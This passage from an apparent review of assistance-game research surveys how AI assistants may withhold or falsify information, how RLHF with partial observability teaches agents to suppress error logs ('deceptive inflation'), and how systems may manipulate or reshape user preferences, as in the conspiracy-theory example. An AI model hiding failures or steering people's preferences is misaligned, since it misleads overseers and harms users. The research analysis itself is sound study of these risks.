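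3. An even more informative policy might exist, and so on without end. To avoid this, the proof selects, among the optimal policies at each step, one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state of the world. No policy can be more informative than that one.

The theorem guarantees that a good solution exists, but the human has to act as that solution requires. The other two reasons for interference arise when the human doesn't.

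### A false label instead of a question

A human is choosing between two computers for a job, and later the assistant will choose one for them. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the processor is made by Intel or AMD. A good choice now earns 1, and a good choice later earns 10. If both computers on offer now are CPU machines, a human who takes the better one reveals which brand they prefer, but not whether they would rather have a GPU.

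The assistant can find out by making one of the two look like a GPU machine. If all the human's possible tastes are equally likely, the expected rewards are:

| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows the real choice | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Assistant shows a false GPU label | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The false label halves the first reward because the human no longer picks by brand, but it doubles the second because the assistant no longer has to guess. It counts as interference both as an action and as a policy.

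An optimal human could make the false label unnecessary. When shown two CPU machines, they could take the first if they like GPUs and the second if they like CPUs, which also earns 10.5. But this requires a code like the one in the roof game and a human willing to accept the worse machine to send a signal. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible.

The assistant also has no reason to interfere if the human can tell it what they want. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. In this example, though, one honest question would be enough and would earn 11, more than the trick earns. Another drawback of the trick is that it gives people false information in order to study them, as did the forced failures that Biechy and colleagues used to detect confirmation bias.

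### A summary instead of the manual

The last reason applies even when neither side has private information. A human has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average.

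A perfectly rational human picks the better option either way. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 does better with the summary:

| What the human sees | Chance of a mistake | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| summary: 4 against 0 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| manual: 7 against 0, or 1 against 0 | 0.1% or 26.9% | 3.86 |

The human sometimes learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters, and the Boltzmann formula then predicts many more mistakes. Emmons and colleagues also offer a more intuitive explanation, that people are more likely to misread a long document. That may be true, but the human in the model understands both documents perfectly and makes mistakes only when choosing.

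The benefit is also small. In this example, the summary is better than the manual by at most about 0.09 for any β. The manual is better when β is below about 0.77, and at β = 0.3 it is better by 0.33. An assistant that overestimates how reliably its user chooses could therefore lose much more by hiding the details than it could gain. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any single decision, full information is at least as good if β is low enough.

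Letting the players communicate wouldn't remove this reason, because neither has private information to share. The reason disappears if the human chooses optimally, or if β is so low that the manual is better.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues used a simulated shopping game to measure the trade-off between passing on the assistant's information and destroying the human's. The game has five products, each worth the sum of two qualities, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first quality, while the assistant sees the second for some or all of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice from the rest.

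The trade-off is easiest to calculate when the assistant sees the second quality of every product and the human always picks the product that looks best to them. The assistant hides the products with the lowest second quality. The chosen product then has these average qualities:

| Products hidden | Quality the human sees | Quality the assistant sees | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
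| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Hiding two or three products is best. Hiding four amounts to choosing for the human and is no better than hiding nothing. If the players could pool what they know, they would average about 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half of what open communication could.

The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, followed the same pattern. An assistant with no private information only lowered the reward by hiding products, while assistants that knew more did best by hiding more. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, even if it knew the second quality of only two. The human in this game doesn't infer anything from a missing product, so the simulations don't test the theorem about whole policies.

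### What a human has to know to avoid being misled

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception because it does not necessarily give the human false beliefs. They prove that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things the human considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference leaves such a human less certain but not systematically wrong. The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy by a rule the human knows, or if the human has only a calibrated prior over the possible policies.

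Someone who doesn't know the policy can easily assume that the shortened CUDA list is complete and that the missing versions are unavailable. This mistake does no harm at first, but it might if they later change the machine's other software and need one of those versions.

Even people who know the policy often fail to use it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only when necessary to show at least three.

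Suppose someone guesses "above", and the four numbers they see average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so they average 70, and the best estimate is (4 × 130 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who forgets the hidden numbers says 130. All participants had correctly answered questions about how the computer chose what to show, yet many ignored the hidden numbers completely. They did so more often when the arithmetic was harder. A reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut this neglect by about half.

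Experience can also help people interpret silence, if they find out what was withheld. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), a sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent. The receiver tried to guess the number, and the sender earned more for higher guesses. A fully sceptical receiver would treat silence as a 1, but receivers guessed too high, so senders with a 2 usually profited by hiding it. Over 45 rounds, receivers became sceptical enough only if they learned the true number after each round. Senders and receivers had conflicting interests, unlike the players in an assistance game, but both games require the human to draw conclusions from missing information.

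Users of real AI systems rarely know the policy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an AI adviser was more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured what the participant was already inclined to choose. This resembles the selection rule in Enke's experiment, except that nobody tells participants the rule. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could say when they are hiding something and let users override it. The effect of Enke's reminder suggests that such a notice would help, though it probably wouldn't be enough for everyone.

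### When training rewards appearances

An assistant has a much worse reason to hide things if its reward depends on what the human believes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs a driver and can then try to install CUDA, but the rater sees only the log. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt.

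The whole task is worth 11 if CUDA installs, 1 if the agent stops after the driver, −4 if the installation visibly fails, and −4 − r if it fails and the agent hides the error. Here r measures how much the rater dislikes hidden errors. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped. A hidden failure therefore looks as if it were worth

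(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

which is better than the −4 of a visible failure whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r = 1 and the installation works half the time, the averages are:

| | True value | Apparent value, p = 0.5 | Apparent value, p = 0.9 | Apparent value, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

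RLHF selects the policy that looks best to the rater, so if the rater is moderately suspicious, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A very suspicious rater can cause the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make a good impression. For instance, it may try to prove that an installation succeeded by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy has at least one of these faults.

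The assistant in the first CUDA example turned the log on because its payoff was the result of the experiment, not the rater's impression. In the last column of the table, the rater knows that a missing message means a hidden failure, so the apparent and true values are equal. Lang and colleagues prove that these values are equal whenever the rater knows the agent's policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

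In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see and how the rater would interpret it produced the best policy three times, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the ratings that the rater valued a successful installation equally in both cases. The method also needs the rater's beliefs as an input, which a designer could only estimate.

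## When the assistant can change what the human wants

The argument that a shared payoff removes the incentive to exploit people assumed that the assistant could not change θ. Even in the models where people were still learning their preferences, those preferences stayed fixed. Real preferences change with experience, including the experience of using an assistant every day. If the assistant can make a person want something easier to provide, it may receive a higher payoff without having helped them.

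### One move that changes the goal

Stuart Armstrong showed that this problem can arise within the ordinary rules of an assistance game. In his game's opening state, no action earns any reward and the next state doesn't depend on what anyone does. One of the assistant's possible first actions is manipulative, such as a trick, a drug or very effective propaganda. If the assistant takes it, the human follows the best policy for a different goal, θ′, from then on. Otherwise the human follows the best policy for θ.

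The game's definition allows such a human, because the human's actions may depend on everything the assistant has done. Armstrong supposes that the assistant doesn't know θ or θ′ but understands people well enough to predict the switch.

For example, suppose a person wants to learn the piano, and the pair can earn 6 points towards that. After the manipulation the person wants to watch videos, which is easier, and the pair can earn 9. The assistant could interpret this person in several ways:

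| Assistant's interpretation | Score if it manipulates | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants the piano, and manipulation makes them act against this | 1 | 6 |
| The person wants videos, and acts against this unless manipulated | 9 | 0 |
| Manipulation replaces one goal with the other | 9 | 6 |
| The person always had one compound goal: videos after manipulation, piano otherwise | 9k | 6 |

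The first two rows both treat the person as partly irrational, but only the first protects them. By the Occam's razor argument, we can't tell from the person's behaviour which row is right, so the designer has to specify which actions count as manipulation. This remains a problem because the assistant can't already recognise all of its own manipulative actions.

In the third row, the person has two goals, one after the other, and the assistant effectively chooses the one that is easier to satisfy.

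The compound goal in the last row can be written as

R(θ″) = I · R(θ′) + (1 − I) · R(θ)

where I is 1 if the assistant manipulated the person and 0 if it didn't. The reward now has to depend on the history of the game as well as the current step. On this interpretation θ″ never changes, so the assistant is only learning about a fixed fact. Armstrong objects that the interpretation is false, since the person knew θ and not θ″, and that the assistant still chooses the goal in practice.

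He also points out that the two halves have no common scale. Multiplying every reward for videos by a positive number k does not change how the person behaves after the manipulation. But it can change what the assistant does. The assistant manipulates the person if k is 1 and leaves them alone if k is ½, because manipulation then yields a reward of only 4.5, compared with 6 for leaving them alone. No observation of the person can reveal k, so the assistant's choice depends on its prior over k.

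A designer might try to remove the gain from manipulation by setting the scales so that both halves are worth the same. This requires a way to recognise compound goals, and Armstrong doubts that there is a natural one. If θ‴ is the reverse compound (piano after manipulation, videos otherwise), then R(θ) = I · R(θ‴) + (1 − I) · R(θ″), so the simple goal can equally be written as a mixture of the two compounds. Many ordinary wants are also conditional, such as wanting food only when hungry.

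### Choosing a goal or learning about one

Rohin Shah replied that an assistant which rigs its own conclusions in this way is not playing an assistance game optimally. He contrasted two designs. In the first, an estimator infers what the person wants by a fixed rule, and a separate actor, which knows how the world works, tries to maximise the reward the estimator calculates. This actor has a reason to feed the estimator misleading evidence.

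In their heroin example, suppose the estimator starts with a 10% probability that a person wants heroin. It assumes that someone who has been given some will ask for more 90% of the time if they want it and 10% of the time if they don't. In reality, everyone who is given some asks for more. By Bayes' rule, a request raises the estimator's probability to 50%. The actor can predict the request with certainty, so it can always produce this increase by giving the person heroin.

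In an assistance game, the assistant uses the same beliefs to draw inferences and to choose actions. If it has the estimator's mistaken model, it expects a request only 18% of the time. A request would raise its probability from 10% to 50%, and silence would lower it to about 1.2%. Weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each outcome is, these average to exactly the original 10%. This property, called conservation of expected evidence, holds for any assistant that updates a belief about a fixed θ. The assistant might still give the person heroin to see what happens and then draw the wrong conclusion from the request, but it can't plan to make that conclusion more likely.

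Armstrong answered that the assistant could do the same harm without tricking any part of itself. Suppose it learns that people refuse heroin if asked beforehand and demand it once they have had some. If it assumes that people know their own goals and pursue them rationally, it needs a reward function that fits both facts. One such function is "no heroin if asked first, heroin if given it first". The easiest way to satisfy it may be to give people heroin without asking.

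Shah agreed that inferring people's goals by assuming they are rational would be strange and probably unsafe. He claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its learning relative to the game's prior. In such a game, a person who doesn't want heroin can't later come to want it. If real people do, the policy is no longer optimal for them, and its behaviour will depend on how it generalises to a situation it wasn't designed for.

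Armstrong also gave a more benign example, in which a person feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would find them their favourite food after a few tries. Most people would let an assistant gently argue for strawberries, but they wouldn't let it force heroin on anyone or want it to prevent all changes of taste. Shah conceded that assistance games don't come close to addressing how people acquire new preferences. His argument is about keeping a belief about θ accurate, but if a person's wants really change, there may be no single θ for the belief to describe.

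### A decision problem with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the change into the model itself. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. It differs from an ordinary MDP mainly in its transition function,

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of the person's next θ as well as the next state of the world. The AI's action a can affect both. Here θ covers anything that influences how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

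Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows the person's current θ, every θ they could come to have, and what would bring each one about. The AI in an assistance game doesn't know this much. They make this generous assumption to show that a difficulty remains even when nothing is left to infer. If different policies are best under the person's different possible reward functions, the designer has to decide which of those functions should count.

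In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts if the system stops. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracies at −100. Once converted, he values them at −100 and 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Preferences used to judge every step | Never show | Always show |
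|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the time | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

If the designer counts Bob's initial preferences, the system does not convert him. If the designer counts his preferences at each moment, the system accepts a loss of 100 on the first step to gain 100 on each later one, so conversion yields a net gain from the third step onwards. Counting only his final preferences is worse still, because the sum then omits his initial objection and conversion yields a gain even in a one-step game.

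Optimizing for initial preferences isn't safe in general, though. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, it will keep him one, and convert him back if he drifts away. The system can also push people away from the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement, and will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that optimizes for his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

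### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. This is what the best policy does under each, when Bob begins with his original preferences and Derek with his ambition:

| What the objective counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| current preferences at each step | convert | leave alone |
| final preferences | convert | encourage until the last step |
| initial preferences | leave alone | encourage |
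| the preferences he would have had without the AI | leave alone | encourage |
| current preferences, if the AI may not alter their course | leave alone | leave alone |
| current preferences, looking only one step ahead | leave alone | encourage |
| one set of preferences chosen by the designer | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| all the preferences he could come to have, none of which may rate the outcome below inaction | leave alone | leave alone |

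The last objective, ParetoUD, allows influence as long as every possible version of the person finds the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because showing him anything lowers the total as judged by his original preferences. The fifth objective is similarly cautious. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too risk-averse to be much use.

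Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon can make gradual persuasion impossible or unrewarding, but a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for that reason. But if the objective scores each step by the user's preferences at that time, an AI with a long enough horizon will permanently change those preferences whenever it can raise the long-run average reward by doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove this for deterministic problems with two possible sets of preferences.

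Existing systems resemble several of these objectives. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts the preferences the user has at each click. RLHF is closer to counting final preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

An AI's choice can depend heavily on how it compares scores between different versions of a person. Suppose someone values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they value these at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. But an AI that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step gets 15 over three steps by leaving them alone, and 45 by influencing them twice and then stopping. The second reward function is the first with 20 added to every value, and behaviour can't reveal such a constant. Armstrong found the same difficulty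 with compound goals.

Even agreement on the rewards and transitions wouldn't settle what the AI should do. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Her rewards and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would think it fine to nudge her and wrong to convert him. No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can treat the two cases differently.

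### A budget for changing someone

One way to treat Bob and Diana differently is to add information to the model. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate what people believe from what they want, and let the AI pursue its best estimate of their well-being only within certain limits. For example, the AI may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This limit would probably rule out converting Bob while allowing the AI to nudge Diana. It might not rule out heroin, since a person can be addicted without believing anything false.

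Another limit applies to the amount of influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have at time t under the AI's policy and under a reference policy. The AI must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t, and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ is a cap and B is a budget for the whole interaction. The reference policy might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, the influence of a human tutor.

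Suppose someone puts a weight on short videos, from 0 to 1, that would stay at 0.2 under the reference policy. If the AI moves the weight to 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and then 0.4, its distances from 0.2 are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. A cap on the distance at each step would have to be at least 0.2 to allow this, and the four steps use a total of 0.5 from the AI's budget.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the reference. An AI could move the person by 0.2 in a single step and stay within the cap, while a gradual shift of 0.3 over many years would exceed it. Any lasting change also keeps using up the budget, so a lasting shift of 0.01 exhausts a budget of 1 after 100 steps, even if the person is glad of it. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it would count no influence from an AI that was equally likely to push someone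 0.3 up or 0.3 down.

A third limit requires that people not regret what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. The converted Bob would have no regrets, so this limit can't prevent manipulation without the others. Under the remaining two, the AI should avoid aggravating conflicts between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and should preserve the person's options when it is unsure what they want.

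Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences and distances, what the reference policy should be, and how large the budgets should be. Those choices would determine most of what the AI is allowed to do.

### When norms change around the user

An assistant can also do harm by holding preferences still. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant and social conditions keep changing. They represent a person's values by a point V, the assistant's record of those values by M, and the values that best suit present conditions by E. For one person and one assistant, the rates of change are

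dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant's record of the person's values pulls those values towards it with strength α, while the values also adapt to conditions at rate w. The assistant updates the record at rate λ. Because the record is built from the past, it always pulls the person towards what they used to value.

If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing them by (1 + α/λ)/w time steps. With w = 0.05, this lag is 20 steps without assistant influence, 40 with the default settings of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, and 100 if α is raised to 0.4. The gap between the person and the assistant's record is 10 steps whenever λ = 0.1. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, so they get no warning that both are falling behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

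Tomašev and colleagues prove that total error always rises with α, the assistant's level of influence, so no constant level of influence is better than none. This follows quite directly from the assumptions that the assistant can only pull people backwards and that success means fitting current conditions. They acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but in the model it counts as a loss.

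Simulations with 1,000 people and their assistants gave similar results. After a sudden change in norms, populations took longer to recover when the assistants had more influence. In one extreme case, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms and kept using their assistants. Updating the assistants' records faster reduced the problem.

The effect can spread if norms follow what people value. If institutions move towards the population's average values at the same rate at which people adapt to conditions (0.05), norms change half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone, and a third as fast once assistants with the default settings are added. In the model, strong social influence also erases differences between communities, though when conditions are stable, this happens whether or not anyone has an assistant.

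As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever a person is far from E. In their simulations, this freed people from outdated values, especially when the assistant also updated its record faster. But the rule requires the assistant to know which values suit present conditions. A designer who supplied that information would be choosing a privileged set of values, as in Carroll and colleagues' seventh objective. None of these results uses data from real people.

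### Which self has authority

Philosophers have argued about this for decades without involving machines. L. A. Paul holds that some experiences change people so deeply that people have no rational basis for choosing those experiences in advance. Richard Pettigrew thinks they can choose by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value. With the numbers above, conversion has the higher average for Bob if his converted self gets more than about 35% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward but doubt that there is a good way to set the weights. They also suspect that the theory double counts, because Bob's horror of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much a contented, converted Bob should matter.

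Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This test fails if the influence has changed the preferences they judge by, since the converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Pettigrew suggests requiring people's agreement both before and after, and ParetoUD extends that idea to every set of preferences a person could reach. ParetoUD protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch.

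Giving priority to a person's initial preferences also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If those people had initially wanted to keep their beliefs, an assistant that counted only initial preferences would have had no reason to hold such conversations, and might have steered them away from anyone who would.

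Most proposals for limiting influence also depend on knowing what the person would have become without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing, but it isn't clear what doing nothing means for a system that must always show something. Social media researchers have compared recommender systems with posts in date order, random posts and no platform, and each comparison can give a different answer about the system's influence. Kanwal and Tran think neutrality is impossible, because any interface makes some actions easier than others and so shapes what people come to want.

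Even a well-defined baseline may not be worth protecting. Someone who is becoming addicted to gambling would, if left alone, come to want it more. If that future is the baseline, an assistant that helped them stop would count as influencing them a great deal. Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention may be needed in such cases to preserve the person's agency, which means that someone has to judge which changes are improvements.

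## When human and assistant learn at the same time

Even when nobody disputes what a person wants, the person and their assistant still have to agree on what each other's actions mean. The theory of optimal joint policies leaves out this step because it assumes a coordinator who gives both players matching policies. Two players who learn separately may never reach matching policies. Suppose in the roof game the human lays the left block for stone, but the assistant builds wood after left. The roof is wrong, so each player switches to the best response to what the other just did. Now the human lays the left block for wood, the assistant builds stone after left, and the roof is wrong again. If both keep switching this way, they never earn any reward. If either had kept the same policy, the other would have matched it after one mistake.

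In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) study a kitchen game in which two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without speaking. They warn that a pair who keep adapting to each other may oscillate or drift without ever agreeing. Training two AI agents together doesn't prepare either for a human partner, because they often develop arbitrary signals that nobody else understands.

### An assistant that commits first

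The players can avoid this chase if one of them commits to a policy. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant commits by announcing its policy at the start of each episode. It then observes how the human responds, but never sees the reward.

In their main example, the pair moves a cart through a 7 by 7 maze of locked doors. The maze contains prizes worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the human knows where they are. The human steers, and the assistant can unlock two doors at each step. When the assistant commits to a policy, it in effect designs a maze for the human, and a new maze can reveal preferences that the old one didn't.

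If the human always responds optimally, the assistant's best commitment is its half of an optimal joint policy, since the human will respond with a policy at least as good as the other half. The assistant then only has to learn the reward. The algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with the human's responses so far, picks one, and commits to the policy that is best under it. If that reward function is wrong, the human's next response may rule it out.

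Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret falls to zero under two main conditions. The assistant must see the human's whole policy after each episode, and any reward function that would mislead the assistant must be one that a human response can show to be wrong. In simulations, the assistant learned more from responses to new policies than from further responses to the same one.

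A human who makes mistakes complicates planning. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 can either take a prize worth 3 or enter a side room, where the assistant may unlock a prize worth 1. If the assistant commits to unlocking it, the human enters the side room 12% of the time and the pair earns 2.76 on average. If it commits to keeping the prize locked, the human enters only 5% of the time and the pair earns 2.86. But once the human is in the side room, unlocking the prize is better. So no single commitment is best in every situation, which breaks an assumption that standard planning methods rely on.

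Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that tracks what will probably happen and what the human expects. It did better than playing the assistant's half of the optimal joint policy. With Boltzmann-rational humans, its advantage was larger when the humans were less reliable.

However, the human in this model doesn't learn. They know the assistant's policy in advance and respond to it according to an unchanging rule, whereas most people have to find out what an assistant does by using it.

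### A repeated game for two learners

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both players learn, and neither sees the other's policy. Their game lasts T rounds, and nature fixes the goal for every round before play begins. Each round has three steps:

1. The human sees the current goal θ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on both actions and θ.

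Each round is a complete small game, like the roof game, rather than one step in a longer task.

The human learns more from a round than the assistant does, because they know θ and can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the reward for the actions actually taken. That is still more than it sees in the maze or the assistive bandit, and it allows the assistant to learn by trial and error without any model of the human. But if the reward comes as a rating from the user, the results hold only if the rating equals the true reward, which the evidence on sycophancy gives reason to doubt.

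Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

R = α · max over πᴴ, πᴬ of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴬ; θₜ)

Here πᴴ assigns a human action to each goal, and πᴬ assigns a response to each human action. The first sum is what the best single pair of policies would have scored over the whole game, and the second is what the players actually scored. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the first sum that the players must match to have zero regret. Suppose the players build 100 roofs, score 1 for each correct one and get 80 right, while the best pair would have got all 100 right. With α = 1 their regret is 20. With α = 0.63 it is −17, because they scored 17 more than 63% of the best pair's total.

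### Choosing a good menu

With N goals, Mᴴ human actions and Mᴬ assistant actions, the number of joint policies is

(Mᴴ to the power N) × (Mᴬ to the power Mᴴ)

In the roof game, this is 2² × 2² = 16. With ten goals and five actions for each player, it is 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or more than 30 billion.

Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human can easily find the best action for each goal separately, so a planner has to search only the assistant's policies. There are 3,125 of these if the human and the assistant have five actions each, and about 10²⁶ if they have 20 each.

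Each assistant policy is like a menu that tells the human what they will get for each action. Suppose a person can ring one of two bells, and the assistant cooks one dish for each bell. The person has six possible moods, all equally likely, and each dish suits some of them:

| Dish | Moods it suits |
|---|---|
| stew | 1, 2, 3 |
| curry | 4, 5, 6 |
| soup | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Adding stew to an empty menu satisfies three moods. If soup is already on the menu, adding stew satisfies only one more. Mathematicians call a function with diminishing returns like this submodular, and there are efficient methods for finding good, though not always perfect, solutions when maximizing one. The simplest is to keep adding whatever helps most. Here that means choosing soup first and then either of the others, which satisfies five moods, while the best menu, stew and curry, satisfies all six.

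Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' more elaborate method first allows fractions of a dish on the menu, which makes the search a smooth problem that standard algorithms can solve, and then randomly rounds the fractions to whole dishes. If the fractions of the dishes that suit a mood add up to 1, the chance that rounding removes all of them is at most 1/e, or about 37%. The method therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the value, or about 63%.

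### A steady human and a quick assistant

So far the planner controls both players. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues separate them as follows:

1. The human runs the planner privately, as if they controlled both players, and feeds it the goals from past rounds.
2. The human plays their own half of the plan. The assistant never sees its half.
3. The human rarely changes the plan. The planner tends to keep its previous choice, and it uses the same random numbers for rounding every time, so the menu stays the same unless the fractions change.
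4. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action. When the first bell rings, the first learner picks a dish, and only that learner updates on the reward.
5. Each learner uses a method such as Fixed-Share, which favours whatever has been working but keeps a little weight on every alternative, so it can switch quickly if a bell changes its meaning.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a variant of Fixed-Share to adapt to partners who change strategy partway through an episode.

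The total regret then has a simple upper limit:

assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT

The planner's regret is how far the plan would fall short of the benchmark even if the assistant followed it perfectly. Tracking regret compares the assistant with one that uses the best policy for each stretch between changes in the plan. The last term covers the small probability, δ, that the plan changes more often than expected.

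If we fix the number of actions and ignore logarithmic factors, the planner's regret over T rounds grows as √T, and the plan changes about √T times. Tracking regret grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of stretches between plan changes, which gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). The average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

If the human changed the plan in every round, there would be T stretches, and the upper bound on tracking regret would grow as fast as T. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues had found a similar condition in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) for an assistant that knows the reward but not how its partner is changing. The assistant's average regret falls to zero if its partner changes little enough from one episode to the next. If the partner can change abruptly, no efficient algorithm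 can guarantee this, assuming that learning parity with noise is computationally hard.

When both players learn, the one that adapts more slowly effectively leads. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) observed this in experiments with people in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. When their machine adapted quickly, play settled where it would have if the human had committed first.

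### A password for changing the plan

After every change of plan, the assistant has to rediscover by trial and error what each action means. If the human can tell the assistant what to do instead, regret grows only as about √T. This requires the players to agree before the game on a code that turns sequences of human actions into assistant policies, and on a random sequence to use as a password. When the plan changes, the human enters the password and then uses the code to spell out the assistant's new policy.

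If each player has five possible actions and the game lasts a million rounds, sending the password takes 18 actions and sending the policy takes another five. The chance that the password ever occurs by accident is at most one in a million. The pair may earn nothing during those 23 rounds, but afterwards the assistant follows the plan exactly. Halving the average regret now takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because distinguishing two options of nearly equal value takes many rounds.

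Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call this arrangement "pseudo-decentralized". It is an open question whether players can reach the same rate without it. People and assistants that share a language already have something like the code, since a person can say that from now on the left block means stone.

Without the code, the guarantee is uninformative for many rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the limit on regret falls below T, the most the players could lose, only after (Mᴴ)⁵ × (Mᴬ)³ rounds. That is 256 rounds for the roof game, where each player has two actions, and about 390,000 when each has five. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the limit may rise more steeply with the number of actions than it needs to, so real players might learn much faster.

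### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

Choosing the best menu includes the maximum coverage problem as a special case. In that problem, one picks k sets from a collection of overlapping sets to cover as many items as possible. In the cooking example, each dish is a set of moods and k is 2. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where k sets can cover all the items from cases where no k sets can cover noticeably more than 63% of them.

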